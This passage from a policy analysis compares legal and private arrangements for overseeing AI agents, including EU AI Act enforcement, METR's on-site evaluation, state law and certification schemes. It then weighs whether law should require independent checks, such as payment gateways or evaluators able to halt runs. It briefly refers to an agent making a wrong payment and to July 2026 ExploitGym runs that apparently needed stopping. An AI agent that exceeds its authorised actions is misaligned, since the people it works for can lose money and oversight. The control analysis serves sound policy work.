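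Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through its ordinary interface or to its source code. If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the provider to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover, including for refusing access.

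On paper, this is the strongest combination of access and power in any of the AI rules. Unlike METR, the Commission doesn't need an invitation, and it can take a model off the market, which the FTC can't do through its deception cases. But its power to order a stop concerns whether a model can be on the market, and the Act largely excludes research and testing done before then. It is therefore doubtful that the Commission could have halted OpenAI's ExploitGym runs in July 2026. Removing a model from the market is also far too drastic a response to one wrong payment.

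### Private certificates for agents

A company buying an agent can also look for a private certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, announced a joint offering in 2026. Desai describes it as pairing two existing products, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. SOC 2 is an accountant's examination of how a service company protects its customers' data and systems. AIUC-1 is a certificate that involves technical tests of the agent, repeated every quarter as risks change.

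Quarterly tests suit products that change several times a year. They also make it harder for a developer to pass once and then weaken the safeguards for the rest of the year. But if the developer replaced the model the day after a test, the certificate could still describe the old model for nearly three months.

The only penalty is losing the certificate, which matters if customers insist on one. The developer presumably pays for the certificate, so the evidence on paid auditors applies here. Retesting by the same certifier isn't a back-check, because nobody else repeats the certifier's work.

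### Can an outsider refuse an action under any of these rules?

The table compares eight of these arrangements. Where a fine is set as both a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, the higher amount applies.

| Arrangement | What it asks for | Who checks, and when | Access | Who can order a stop | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Outside audit | An auditor the company hires, due by 31 December 2026 | Not defined | The company | None, though the FTC might act on a false public claim |
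| Anthropic's arrangement with METR | Outside evaluation | Six METR staff, on site since October 2026 | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Anthropic | None |
| OpenAI's pilots | Outside evaluation | Four organisations, on projects lasting weeks or months | Limited to each project | OpenAI | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Declaration | The state, from January 2027 | What the developer publishes and reports | The developer, unless a court intervenes | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
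| EU, most listed high-risk uses | Declaration, logs and a stop function | The provider, before sale, from December 2027 | Full | The deployer's staff; national authorities can withdraw the system | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, high-risk systems that need outside assessment | Certification, logs and a stop function | A notified body, before sale and at intervals, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical documents and, where necessary, data and the model | As above; the notified body can also withdraw its certificate | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
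| EU, general-purpose models | Declaration, open to official investigation | The Commission, when it chooses, since August 2026 | Documents, the model and source code | The Commission, for models on the market | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AICPA and AIUC offering | Certification | Accountants and technical testers, with quarterly retests | Set by contract | The company using the agent | Loss of the certificate |

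None of these rules gives an independent party the power to refuse a single action by an AI agent. Two provisions in the EU Act come close, and both apply to systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other physical features.

Under Article 14, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. This check can block an action, but the two people work for the deployer. Article 5 goes further for police who want to scan faces in public places in real time. The Act allows this only for a few serious purposes, and a judge or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without authorisation and apply for it within 24 hours, but if they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

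That judge is independent, can refuse and decides beforehand. But the authorisation covers a whole operation, such as a search for one missing child in one district, and the system then makes thousands of comparisons without further approval. This authorisation is closer to the manager approving the supplier than to the gateway checking each bill. The arrangement works because such searches are rare enough for a court to consider each one.

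Outside AI law, the American market access rule does require a broker to block a customer's bad orders, including those from an AI agent.

### Should the law require one?

A legislature could require an independent check before an AI agent takes certain actions, such as making large payments, deleting shared data or changing its own permissions.

The main argument for such a duty is that audits and fines come too late to stop a particular action. The duty would also protect people outside the company, whom the company has less reason to protect than its own money.

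Such a duty would be easier to verify than most of the accord. An inspector could have the agent request a $48,000 payment without approval and see whether the payment fails, whereas it is a matter of opinion whether a company has "robust" controls. The six signatories have also endorsed the aim, since the accord's first layer calls for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unintended ways. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, although it leaves the first layer to the companies.

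The first argument against external enforcement is that whoever runs the check has to see the requests, and often the reasons for them. Anthropic doesn't share customer data even with METR, the evaluator it trusts most. A third-party gateway would constantly handle that data from many companies, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

Legislators would also have to define an "action" in a way that still works after the next few years of technical change. National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful much longer than detailed technical rules. This is a strong objection to a law that lists types of tool call, but a weaker one to a rule about payments above a certain sum, because that rule would still apply when the models change.

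Desai warns that smaller developers might not be able to afford an expensive assurance process, and a compulsory gateway could also be too expensive for them. According to Baker Botts, Ferguson worries that large companies will cite safety when lobbying for rules that keep competitors out. A gateway requirement would also be hard to enforce against someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer.

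Placing the duty on the resource's owner would answer several of these objections. A bank, for example, already sees every payment and has to keep the details confidential, so no new company would have to read the customer's data. It can also refuse an agent's request regardless of which model produced it or where that model runs. The law could reasonably require the bank to enforce a limit or demand proof of approval, but not to judge whether a bill is fair, because the bank would still not know whether the goods had arrived.

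The duty fits research laboratories much less well. An agent that writes and runs its own code can take too many kinds of action for an outsider to sensibly approve them one at a time. A legislature could instead give an embedded evaluator the power to halt a run. This control would be slower, but it could have been enough in July 2026. The evaluator would need to see the alerts as they arrived and have staff on duty at night.

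Either version needs a rule about mistaken refusals. A bank that is liable for every bad payment it allows, but not for the good ones it blocks, will block too many. If it has to compensate customers for every wrongful refusal, it will set its limits so high that they stop almost nothing. An evaluator that could halt a training run costing millions of dollars a day would face the same problem, and might hesitate to do so unless the law protected reasonable mistakes.
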